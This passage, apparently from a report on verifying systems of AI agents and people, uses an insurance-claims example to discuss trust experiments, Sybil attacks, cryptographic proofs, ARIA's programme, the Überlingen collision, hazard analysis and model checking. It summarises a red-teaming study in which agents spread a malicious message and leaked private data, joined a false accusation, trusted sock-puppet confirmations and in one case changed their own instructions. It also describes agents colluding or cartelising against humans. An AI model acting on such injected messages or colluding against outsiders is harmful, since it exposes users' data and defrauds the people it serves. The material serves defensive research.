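Trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and for most models it did not fully recover within the 11 games. Sonnet and Opus also aimed a larger share of their checks at a partner whose two errors came in a row. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at a partner that was wrong in games 1 and 2, and 24% at one that was wrong in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed, so two errors in a row mainly changed which partner the agents checked.

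GPT-5.1 checked least and earned the most coins in all six versions of the experiment, while Gemini Flash earned the fewest. Of Flash's eliminations, 99% happened because nobody had submitted an answer. The ranking of the other models depended on the partner. Gemini Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 when the partner was always right, but fell well behind Sonnet when the partner made two early errors.

Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safe policy. The checking rule supports this, but the game set the size of the penalty by eliminating an agent whenever the team hesitated. In an insurance claim, a day's delay is usually cheaper than a fraudulent payment. Flash was one of the two smaller models, so it may also have hesitated for reasons unrelated to trust. The samples were small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of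 errors.

The scripted partner also had no motive. It made errors on a schedule, so the experiment shows how agents respond to a record of competence. A dishonest partner could build a good record on purpose and cheat once the others stopped checking. The models that saved the most coins by trusting early might then lose more than the other models.

### Reputation and the Sybil problem

The insurer has no record of a shop it has never dealt with, but other customers may have used the shop. Reputation systems pool their experience. Customers rate each transaction, the platform publishes a score, and a shop with a bad score loses future work. This gives shops a reason to be honest as long as the future work is worth more than they could gain by cheating now.

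The incentive disappears if the shop can close its account and start again under a new name. Accounts that are easy to open also allow a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. It can use the extra accounts to praise itself or accuse a rival.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose 1% of repair shops bill for parts they never fit, and three agents tell the insurer that Cedar does. Assume each agent is four times as likely to make this accusation if it is true as if it is false. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. The odds that Cedar is cheating start at 1 to 99, and each independent report multiplies them by 4:

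1/99 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/99

Odds of 64 to 99 are a probability of 39%. But if all three agents are repeating one source, the insurer has only one report, and the odds are 4 to 99, or about 4%. If the source is a rival that would accuse Cedar whether or not the accusation was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 1%.

An insurer that only counted how many accounts agreed would be easy to fool. Ten accounts run by one attacker would raise the insurer's estimate to 99.99%, and the tenth is no harder to create than the first. Honest agents can cause a milder version of this problem if they run on the same model or read the same post.

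How the insurer should respond to a weak report depends on the cost of the response. A 4% chance of losing $500 on a bill is an expected loss of $20, so a $5 check is well worth making, but that chance doesn't justify dropping Cedar from the repair network.

Platforms can make false accounts harder to create by requiring a deposit, a registered business or proof that each account belongs to a different person. They can also count ratings only from customers who paid for a repair, although an attacker could pay itself for repairs that never happened. Stricter entry rules also keep out some honest newcomers, and proof of personhood may require people to give up some privacy.

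Standards for judging whether to trust another party are immature. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which AI agents use blockchains, which are shared records that no single party controls. One proposed standard provides registries for agents' identities, reputations and validation results. Of the 13 standards that directly concerned AI agents, only two were final. Agents also lack a Sybil-resistant identity, one that prevents a single owner from posing as many independent parties, which the survey lists as an open gap. Unique identifiers don't prevent this, because one owner can still register a hundred agents under different names.

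### Attacks on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes researchers' attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and had built up weeks of history. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, and could post in a forum, send private messages, trade and make payments. They voted on one another's posts, and a low score restricted an agent's access to some tools.

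In one test, a malicious message spread from agent to agent without further help from the attacker. It reached all six agents in the group, and each disclosed private data before passing the message on. The message circulated for more than twelve minutes and triggered over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for.

Another test used the platform's reputation system against an innocent agent. The researchers got one agent to post a false accusation and nudged a few others to support it. In the end 42 agents joined in and wrote 299 comments, some with invented evidence. The votes were supposed to help agents judge whom to believe, but here they made the accusation more visible, and an agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes.

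The researchers also created three accounts that vouched for one another, so an agent that looked for confirmation of a false request got it from the same attacker. Many agents then revealed private information, and one changed its own instructions. These agents tried to check, as a rule such as "confirm unusual requests with a second party" would require. Such a rule fails if the requester can choose who confirms the request. The insurer should therefore look up a shop's contact details in its own records instead of using those in the message.

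In another test, an unsuspecting agent collected personal data from a second agent and passed it to the attacker. The second agent never dealt with the attacker and could not have traced the request back to the attacker. Only someone with records of messages across the whole platform could have.

Some agents resisted the attacks. A few refused to treat several matching messages as proof. Others began to post warnings, although their instructions contained little about security. One agent's statement of privacy principles became one of the platform's most popular posts, and other agents later repeated its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

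This is encouraging, but Microsoft Research reports case studies with no comparison group or measured rate of resistance. The warnings also spread through the same posts and votes as the false accusation. An attacker could presumably disguise an accusation as a security warning, and agents that have learned to heed warnings might be more likely to believe it.

Microsoft Research recommends limits on how far and how fast messages can spread, records of which agent told what to whom, and checks that apparent witnesses are independent. It also recommends training models to treat other agents' messages as untrusted. The study did not test how well these measures work.

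### What signatures, trusted hardware and proofs establish

Cryptography provides evidence that does not depend on how many agents vouch for a claim. The main methods verify different properties of a message or a computation.

| Method | What it establishes | What it depends on | Extra cost for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Someone with a particular key approved exactly this message | The owner kept the key secret | Negligible |
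| Trusted hardware | A protected part of a chip ran a particular program | The manufacturer is honest and nobody has broken the protection | Usually modest |
| Challenge period | Nobody showed the result to be wrong before a deadline | At least one honest party reruns the computation and objects to errors | A wait until the deadline |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular program produced this output from this input | The cryptography is sound | Minutes to hours |

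A chip with trusted hardware isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program's code and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. The insurer can compare the fingerprint with that of a version it has already inspected. Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as the most widely used of these approaches for verifying AI computations. They also warn that researchers have broken the protection of some Intel chips, which would undermine every system that relied on them.

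A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. The party that runs the program turns the computation into a very large set of equations and commits to the values at each step, so that it cannot change them later. It then shows that the equations hold without revealing the secret values. If the result were false, the proof would fail with overwhelming probability. A shop could use this to prove that a quote follows from an agreed formula while keeping its wholesale prices secret.

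Proofs of this kind are practical for small programs but slow for language models. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes about two seconds to prove how an image classifier labelled a picture. For Llama 3 8B, a small language model by current standards, the same system needs 150 seconds for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A 100-token answer would take more than four hours. Another system can prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in just under 15 minutes.

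For all these methods, a correct check has a narrow meaning, which Xia and colleagues express as

V(t, π) = accept ⟹ output(t) = claimed(t)

Here t is a transaction, π is the proof that comes with it, and V is the procedure that checks the proof. If V accepts, the computation produced the claimed output, but the formula does not include the computation's purpose.

Suppose the insurer commits to one assessment model and attaches to every decision a proof that the committed model produced it. A driver can then be sure that the insurer did not switch to a stricter model for that claim. But if the model's instructions are to undervalue older cars, every unfair decision will still come with a valid proof, and a zero-knowledge proof could even keep those instructions secret. The proof also does not show that the inputs were true, so a decision based on a photo of someone else's bumper could have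 a valid proof.

Proofs become more useful once someone has examined the program. If an auditor finds that a short pricing program is fair, a proof can show that the insurer used the same program on each later claim. The auditor cannot determine whether a language model is fair by reading its billions of parameters, and tests cover only some of the situations it will encounter. A proof can also show that a payment stayed below a limit, but someone must choose the limit first.

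### ARIA's plan for agents that may be misaligned

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £49.8 million on tools that would let agents deal with one another securely. Its programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), separates three things that agents need to represent people well: alignment with their users, enough intelligence for the task, and the ability to coordinate with other agents that may be hostile. ARIA argues that researchers can work on coordination separately and make progress "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

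The idea is plausible because many safeguards already don't depend on goodwill. If the payment service releases money only after it receives a signed result from the parking-sensor test, a dishonest shop cannot collect payment just by claiming it did the work. ARIA wants agents to set up such arrangements themselves, quickly and without an intermediary. An agent would turn its user's wishes into a security policy, negotiate a shared policy with the other side, choose or design a protocol to enforce it, and report back with evidence. In one of ARIA's examples, a lender proves it has deleted a customer's financial history after making a decision.

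ARIA also funded a short study of whether agents can design, negotiate and follow agreements of this kind. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro compares these agreements to the contracts that people and companies sign when they do not trust each other.

ARIA plans to test the tools in an Arena, a physical space in the UK where agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), issued in March, set aside about £10 million for the Arena. It proposed scoring agents separately on how well they complete tasks and respect their security policies, because an agent that never talks to anyone is secure but useless. The tentative prizes were £250,000 each quarter and £1 million each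 season.

The Arena is not yet open. ARIA originally planned to launch it in October 2026, but the web page for ARIA's *Scaling Trust* now gives early 2027 as the date. Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design are building the Arena and have published an initial specification. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects and two theory teams. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) planned for four to six tooling teams and, for theory, three research centres and four to twelve other teams. The theory part of the programme, which is meant to supply formal guarantees, is therefore still short of its planned size, though applications remain open.

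Tools for secure cooperation also help agents cooperate against people, which is a serious objection to them. Binding promises would have solved the problem of the driver and the insurer who each paid for an expert's report, but they could also stabilise a cartel. Suppose the insurer pays the winning shop its own quote, and Ash and Birch agree that Ash will win at $1,190. Birch, whose costs are $1,000, could break the agreement, quote $1,150 and make $150. This temptation protects the insurer, but it disappears if the two agents can sign an automatically enforced contract with a $500 penalty for undercutting. If they can also keep the contract secret, the insurer may never learn why the price went up.

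ARIA acknowledges this danger in its own list of risks, which includes the possibility that agents with knowledge of cryptography will "collude and cartelise against humans". *Open Challenges In Multi-agent Security* (2026) warns that collusion may be hard to prevent by restricting how agents communicate, because the free-form exchanges that make agents useful for many tasks also make secret collusion possible.

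ARIA could reply that criminals and careless companies will build such tools anyway, and that open development gives defenders a chance to study them. It also does not claim that secure coordination removes the need for alignment. Its argument is strongest for protecting the parties to a deal from each other, since security measures work whatever the other party intends. It is much weaker for protecting people outside the deal, who need some way to see or block what the parties agree.

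The proposed scores have the same limitation. Ash's and Birch's agents could complete their tasks and obey their security policies while overcharging the insurer. ARIA plans to have an independent safety committee advise on the design of challenges, and the committee could ask for challenges in which agents lose points for harming outsiders.

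## How does verifying a whole system with people in it differ from checking a model?

ARIA's proposed scores measure agents, as most AI safety tests do. The result of an insurance claim also depends on an officer with a long queue, a manager who wants it shorter, and rules about whose decision counts when two parties disagree. A developer can test a model thoroughly without examining any of these.

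| | Checking a model | Verifying the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Object examined | One version of a model, perhaps with its tools | Agents, services, people and the rules that connect them |
| Property sought | The model behaves as its specification requires | The joint outcome stays within limits, such as no payment without authority |
| Who can see the evidence | The developer, who can rerun the model and inspect its internal activity | Each organisation sees its own records, and often nobody sees them all |
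| How long a result stays valid | Until the developer changes the model | Until anyone changes a model, a form, a contract or a staffing plan |
| Who can repair a fault | The developer | Whoever controls the faulty link, which may take several organisations |

Results about a whole system can go out of date quickly. Suppose the claims system has seven parts, including three models, the claim form and the staff rota, and each changes once a year on average. Some part then changes about every seven weeks, so an annual review is soon out of date. Assume-guarantee contracts reduce the rework. If a new quoting agent meets every guarantee that the old one met, the insurer doesn't have to redo the rest of its analysis. But the insurer first has to know about the change, and Cedar may not report it.

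Repairs can also stall between organisations. If two companies' agents read the same date differently, either company could fix the problem, but each may wait for the other to do it.

Verifying a whole system still depends on research on single models. The insurer needs to know how often a model misreads a policy, whether it follows instructions planted in a quote, and whether two copies tend to make the same mistakes. It can use those results to work out which promises it can write into a contract for that component. Developers can also train away a tendency, such as deferring to other agents, that the insurer would otherwise have to guard against at every link.

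### When separate checks are enough

Engineers have long handled complicated machines by examining each part and combining the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to hazard analysis, list the conditions under which this works:

- The parts operate independently.
- Each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole.
- There are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
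- An analyst can examine the interactions two at a time and combine the results.

An aircraft's weight meets these conditions because it is the sum of its parts' weights, but the safety of a claims system can violate all of them. Shen and colleagues' agents behaved differently in teams, and in Heng's theory, arrangements can be consistent in pairs but impossible together. Agents that learn from past approvals also create a feedback loop.

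Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington State that installed an anti-theft device to disable any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device worked as its designers intended and disabled them during the crossing. The ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks removed the cars.

People's behaviour can depend on seemingly unrelated details. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. The simulator did not show the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so the pilots braked harder and for longer. Testing the pedals alone would not have revealed the cause, and the best fix was to change the software.

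### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard both planes. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the events.

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, an automatic collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. When a collision is about 35 seconds away, the two units coordinate, and one crew receives an order to climb and the other an order to descend.

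| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller instructs the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS issues a climb order to the Tupolev and a descend order to the Boeing; within seconds both aircraft are descending |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not notice the message |
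| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues an order to the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down."

The BFU found no technical defect in either aircraft and no sign that TCAS had malfunctioned. It concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, and the Boeing would then have had no order to descend. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator (FAA), adds that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

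The written rules did not settle whether TCAS or air traffic control took precedence. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "back-up" to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order. The Boeing's operator trained its crews to follow TCAS. The FAA reports that both crews were following the procedures they had learned, while the BFU counts the Tupolev's descent against TCAS as an immediate cause. Both judgements can be right, because the Tupolev crew's choice was dangerous but looked reasonable given its documents.

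Other protections were missing that night, and nobody had assessed the combined risk. The Zurich controller was alone because a colleague had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode for maintenance, and the controller did not know that this had turned off a visual warning that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but the lines were down. The Zurich controller also had to keep moving to a second workstation, with its own screen and radio frequency, to handle a delayed Airbus.

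A near miss had already shown that a controller's instruction and a TCAS order could conflict. In January 2001, a Japan Air Lines crew obeyed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend, although TCAS had ordered a climb. The other aircraft was following its own TCAS order to descend. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the evasive manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

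### What changed after the accident

In August 2002, ICAO, the international aviation body, warned its member states in *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) that controllers may not know about a TCAS order and may contradict it. Revised international procedures, which took effect in November 2003, stressed that crews must follow the order and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

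Engineers also revised TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a training guide from Europe's air navigation organisation, describes a flaw in the version that both aircraft carried. If two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude as they converged, TCAS did not reverse its orders even when one crew was disobeying. The revised version detects the disobedience and reverses its order to the complying crew, so it could have responded to the Tupolev's descent.

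The repair took years. Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT research centre that helped to evaluate it, says it was proposed in 2004. The new standard appeared in 2008, and Europe required existing aircraft to meet it by December 2015. A company can replace a faulty model in its own software much faster than thousands of aircraft owners can replace a shared safety device.

The BFU's recommendations covered air traffic control as well as the cockpit. They included at least two controllers on active duty at all times, an indicator that shows when the conflict warning is off, and an audible warning that continues until someone acknowledges it. The BFU also wanted TCAS to automatically send controllers the orders it gives pilots, so that controllers would not depend on a radio message from a busy crew.

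An insurer could create the same kind of conflict. Suppose the officer phones Cedar to stop a repair just as the assessment agent approves it. If the mechanics follow the officer's instruction but Cedar's ordering software acts on the agent's approval, Cedar buys $1,500 of parts for a repair that nobody will do. A rule that the officer's latest decision always wins would help only if Cedar's software receives that decision.

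### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, issues control actions and receives feedback about their effects. It also has a process model, which is its representation of the current situation. Accidents can happen when the process model is wrong, even if every part works.

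In Zurich, the controller believed that the Boeing was still flying level and that he had already solved the conflict. The radio message correcting this came while another aircraft was calling. The Tupolev crew received orders from two sources, neither of which had access to the other's decisions. Leveson and Thomas note that parallel controllers can be useful when someone has to act fast, but they also create coordination problems and unclear responsibility.

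STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies this model before an accident occurs. The claims officer's approval of a $3,400 invoice from Cedar illustrates STPA's four steps.

The analyst first defines the losses, which are any outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Here they include an injured pedestrian, money paid for work that Cedar never did, and a driver left without a car. The analyst then looks for hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is a claim closed before the parking sensors pass their test. The insurer can prevent this, even though it cannot control who walks behind the car. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the insurer must not close the claim until the sensors have passed.

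**2. Control structure.** A diagram shows who can direct whom and what feedback they receive. The officer can approve, refuse or reopen the claim. The payment service acts on an approval. The officer receives the assessment agent's summary and can request the full file. This step may already reveal a gap, such as a test result that goes to Cedar but never reaches the insurer.

**3. Identify unsafe control actions.** Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a control action can be unsafe.

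| Kind | Example for the officer's approval |
|---|---|
| Not giving it causes a hazard | The officer leaves a valid invoice unapproved, and Cedar keeps the car |
| Giving it causes a hazard | The officer approves an invoice although the sensors failed their test |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The officer approves the invoice before the test result arrives |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The officer lets Cedar bill without review for a month, and the permission stays open after a fraud warning |

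Approving one invoice has no duration, so the fourth kind applies only to a standing permission. Each entry must also name the circumstances, because approving an invoice is usually safe.

**4. Find the loss scenarios.** The analyst asks why a competent officer might approve the invoice without a passed test. These are some possible answers:

- The summary reads "sensors checked", but a mechanic only looked at them.
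- The file has a blank field for the test, and the officer assumes that this car did not need one.
- The officer's checklist covers the price and the policy but not safety.
- A manager has told the officer to clear every invoice under $5,000 by Friday.

The analyst also looks for cases where a safe decision has no effect. For example, the officer might refuse the invoice after the payment service has already acted on the assessment agent's approval.

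Telling the officer to be more careful might help with the blank field but would do little about the other causes. A stronger safeguard is to have the payment service hold the money until it receives a signed test result. The analyst would then examine that rule, because a lost result could leave the driver without a car.

### People as checkers

Many designs rely on a person to catch an AI agent's mistakes. One danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result without looking for contrary evidence, or to overlook a problem because no alarm has sounded. People can come to rely on an alarm without noticing. For example, the BFU thought that a controller who knew the visual warning was off might have planned more cautiously.

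The Tupolev crew made the opposite mistake by trusting a person over a machine that was right. General advice to distrust automation would have made that accident more likely. A checker needs to know which source to trust in which situation, which takes clear rules and practice. The crew had completed TCAS training but had never practised in a simulator equipped with it.

People checking a system may also miss faults when they are paying attention. In Anthropic's trading trial, people hardly noticed when a weaker agent had got them worse prices. Cemri and colleagues' annotators at first disagreed widely about why teams of agents had failed. Neither result measures automation bias, but both suggest that access to a record is not enough for reliable oversight.

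Time limits what even a good checker can do. Suppose an officer has six hours for 120 referrals, and a summary takes one minute to read while a full file takes 20. The officer can read 12 files in full and 108 summaries. If a full reading catches 90% of errors and a summary only 20%, the officer catches

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%

With 30 referrals a day, the same officer could read 17 files in full and catch about 60%. These figures are invented, but they show why we can infer little about safety from the fact that a human reviews every case. The officer could do better by choosing the riskiest files, if the summaries are good enough to identify them.

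### When people delegate and when they verify

An officer's habits also change with experience. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models this change with five strategies. Applied to the claims officer, they would look like this:

- **Reflective augmentation:** the officer treats the agent's recommendation as a prompt for objections and accepts only a conclusion that the officer can justify independently.
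- **Supervisory verification:** the agent recommends, and the officer checks the facts before approving.
- **Collaborative synthesis:** the officer and the agent revise a settlement together over several rounds.
- **Selective offloading:** the officer accepts small claims quickly and examines large ones closely.
- **Instrumental delegation:** the officer accepts recommendations by default unless an error is obvious.

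Three signals move a person between strategies: trust in the system (τ), errors the person has noticed (ε) and the effort that checking takes (κ). Hila writes the next strategy as

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, zₜ, hₜ, ω), where zₜ = (τₜ, εₜ, κₜ)

Here sₜ is the current strategy, hₜ is the history of past interactions and ω is the type of user. A user who values understanding may delegate more as trust grows, then return to checking after finding errors. A cautious user may end up checking only the important cases. A user who values output may come to accept nearly everything, which Hila calls throughput lock-in.

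The weak point is that ε counts only errors that the person notices. Suppose 2% of summaries contain a serious mistake that only the full file reveals. An officer who reads 50 full files a week will find one of these mistakes a week on average. An officer who cuts back to five will find one every ten weeks, and may conclude that the agent has improved. That seems to justify reading even fewer files, which hides more of the mistakes. The insurer could break this cycle by planting a few known mistakes and telling officers afterwards which ones they missed.

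Hila also extends the model to groups, where delegation that suits each person can produce a prisoner's dilemma that lowers everyone's standards of evidence. If the insurer ranks officers by the number of claims they close, a careful officer falls behind colleagues who approve without reading. All of them might prefer a workplace where everyone checks, but none gains by checking alone. Hila proposes communication and institutional norms as remedies, which here could mean a minimum reading time for large claims or credit for errors found.

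The model explains how oversight can decay without anyone deciding to abandon it, but it does not predict how quickly this will happen at a particular insurer. Hila chose the three paths because they seemed plausible, and the function f has no measured values.

### What formal models of operators leave out

To analyse people and software together, engineers can represent a person as a set of states and rules. A simple model of the officer might contain a belief b about whether the sensors passed, and the rule "approve if b is true and the price is within the policy". A separate variable t records whether they really passed. Software can then search the possible sequences of events for one that ends in

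approve and not t

The search would find the sequence in which the summary reads "sensors checked" after only a glance. If the payment service checks t itself, the search finds no such sequence, and the insurer has a proof that holds within the model.

Human mistakes add to the cases that must be searched. If an officer can perform, skip or delay each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. With two officers, there are about 3.5 billion. Software can often search very large sets efficiently, so the size may be manageable. But people also do things that nobody put in the model, such as phoning a friend at the repair shop or approving a batch of files before lunch.

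TCAS illustrates the difficulty, because its designers had to make assumptions about pilots. They expected a crew to reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds of an order. The Boeing crew, which the BFU judged to have reacted correctly, took about 12 seconds to do so. The Tupolev crew flew in the opposite direction to its order. The wording of one order also caused trouble. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that the crew should reduce its rate of climb or descent, but EUROCONTROL describes numerous cases in which pilots increased it. The revised version uses "Level off, level off" instead.

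Leveson and Thomas object more generally to assigning failure probabilities to people and software, because people and software don't err at random the way worn parts fail. An officer's chance of missing a problem depends on the queue, the summary they read and what happened the day before. An insurer can still measure how many planted mistakes its officers miss in an ordinary week, but the result becomes a poor guide when the workload doubles or a new agent starts writing the summaries.

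A formal model is better at showing that a bad outcome is possible than at showing how often it will happen. Analysts using STPA consider what an officer might believe and why, without needing the complete set of rules for the officer's behaviour that a formal model requires.

### Safety cases

A safety case brings such analyses together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim about the whole, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence and assumptions for each. For the claim that the insurer never closes a bumper repair before the sensors pass, part of the argument might look like this:

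| Smaller claim | Evidence | Needs review when |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service holds the money until a test passes | A proof or tests of the payment rule | Anyone changes the rule or adds an exception |
| Each test result belongs to the right car | Signed results that include the car's identification number | A shop changes its test equipment |
| No officer can override the rule alone | Access settings and a log of overrides | The insurer changes staff roles |
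| Officers have time to examine disputed results | Workload records and the share of planted mistakes caught | The queue passes an agreed limit |

Small doubts about each claim add up, as they do along a chain of handoffs. If the insurer is 95% confident in each of the four claims, its confidence that all of them are true could be as low as 80%. The main claim could also be false for a reason that none of the four covers, such as a test that passes a faulty sensor.

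Results about a whole system soon go out of date, so it helps to write down when each claim in the safety case needs review. If Cedar buys new test equipment, the insurer can then review one claim instead of redoing the whole case. Cedar must agree to report the purchase, so the safety case may need its own contract terms. An insurer that writes its own safety case has a reason to find it convincing, so an outside reviewer should look for flaws in it.

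### Analysts' imagination and missing failure rates

A hazard analysis can cover only what its analysts think of. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), a case study of using ChatGPT for STPA, describes the search for unsafe control actions as highly dependent on the analyst's expertise. For example, someone who has never repaired a car may not know that replacing a bumper can disturb the parking sensors.

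Defenders reply that the method structures the analyst's imagination. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points to guide phrases such as "too late" and "missing control action", which prompt analysts to consider each possibility in turn. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a formal layout for loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds of unsafe control action as provably complete. Completeness guarantees that every unsafe approval fits one of the four kinds, but not that the analyst will think of the circumstances in which an approval would be unsafe.

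They also report that in comparative studies STPA found every cause identified by older methods and many more, though as proponents of the method they are not neutral. Still, the guide phrases would have led an analyst of TCAS to ask what happens if a crew descends when it should climb. The near miss in Japan had already shown that danger before Überlingen, so the aviation authorities' slow response was a bigger problem in that case than any failure to imagine the hazard.

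STPA also doesn't produce a failure rate. If a second officer costs $80,000 a year and a new check in the payment service costs $30,000, STPA can show which scenarios each would block, but not how much money each would save.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to a safety case for advanced AI, replies that expert judgement may be the best available basis when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. Calculated rates can be unreliable for events without precedent. In an aviation example from Leveson and Thomas, a manufacturer calculated that a type of battery failure would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

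One bad estimate does not make all estimates useless, but this argument is stronger for some losses than for others. An insurer that makes thousands of payments a year can count the wrong payments and compare the two safeguards by their results. It cannot wait until enough pedestrians have been injured to calculate a rate, so it has to look for ways a claim could close without a sensor test and block them in advance.

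## What can be proved about such a system?

A hazard analysis finds only the dangerous sequences its analysts think of. Model checking leaves the search to software, as in the simple model of the claims officer. Engineers describe a system as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and write a rule the system must follow. A program then examines every sequence of steps the description allows. If a sequence breaks the rule, the program prints it as a counterexample. If none does, the program has proved that the system, as described, always follows the rule.

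### Searching every sequence

Suppose the insurer adds a backstop to its payment service that blocks any payment above $5,000 without prior human approval. A small model of a single $6,000 payment could look like this.

| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| 1. No approval | The officer approves (go to 2) |
| 2. Approved | The officer withdraws the approval (1), or the service checks it and queues the payment (3) |
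| 3. Approved, payment queued | The service pays (5), or the officer withdraws the approval (4) |
| 4. Approval withdrawn, payment queued | The service pays (6) |
| 5. Paid with approval | Nothing |
| 6. Paid without approval | Nothing |

Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, which adds expressions about time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and F means "eventually". The rule becomes

G (paid → approved)

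or "in every state, if the service has paid, an approval is in force".

State 6 breaks the rule, so the program works backwards from there. It first adds state 4, the only state that can lead to state 6 in one step, and then adds states 3, 2 and 1 in the same way. Every claim starts in state 1, so the rule can fail. In the counterexample, the officer approves, the service queues the payment, the officer withdraws the approval, and the service pays anyway. A tester might never think to withdraw an approval in the few minutes before a transfer.

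The insurer can fix this by having the service check the approval again at the moment of payment and cancel the payment if the approval is no longer in place. State 4 then leads back to state 1. No step leads to state 6 any more, so the rule holds.

Real systems have many more states. Five parts with 20 states each have 20⁵ = 3.2 million joint states, and ten such parts have about 10 trillion. A program that examines a million states a second would need about three seconds to search the first system and about four months to search the second. Many tools store large sets of states as logical formulas instead of listing each state. This often saves a lot of work, but it isn't guaranteed to.

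### What a coalition can achieve

Some requirements concern what particular people are able to do. For example, a driver who disputes a settlement should be able to get a decision from a person, even if the insurer's agents don't cooperate. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express this:

⟨⟨driver, officer⟩⟩ F decided

The formula is true if the driver and the officer have a joint strategy that eventually leads to a decision, whatever everyone else does. The officer has authority to reopen any claim, but suppose the software shows the officer only claims that the assessment agent has referred. The assessment agent could then hold back a dispute forever, so the formula is false. A button that sends disputes straight to the officer would make the formula true.

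An ATL formula that names no agents inside its brackets means that a property holds whatever anyone does. Safety limits should normally take this form. Proving that a dishonest shop has no strategy for forcing an unapproved payment is weaker, because the payment might still happen by luck. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, point out that when one side cannot force an outcome, the other side may still be unable to prevent it. For example, if two agents each name Monday or Tuesday at the same moment, neither can force the days to match or to differ.

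A strategy is also limited to the information its owner observes. If the officer's summary doesn't show whether the bumper was already cracked before the accident, the officer has to treat both cases alike and will get one of them wrong. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions of success. Under the "objective" definition, a strategy has to work only from the actual state, so "always pay" succeeds if the bumper was in fact sound. Under the "subjective" definition, a strategy has to work from every state the officer considers possible, and no strategy can do that here. The subjective definition suits an insurer that wants its officers to be able to know that they are right.

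### How hard the checks are

How hard a system is to check depends on what its agents see and remember, and on how engineers write the model down. Engineers can list every joint state and step, or they can describe each part separately and let the software work out the combinations. The second description is much shorter, since 40 yes-or-no variables can describe about a trillion states.

| What to check | Every state and step listed | Compact description |
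|---|---|---|
| An ordinary rule, in the temporal logic CTL | Time proportional to model size times rule length | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL, full information | The same | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL, partial information, no memory | Δ₂P-complete | PSPACE-complete or P^NEXP-complete, depending on the format |
| ATL, partial information, full memory | Undecidable | Undecidable |

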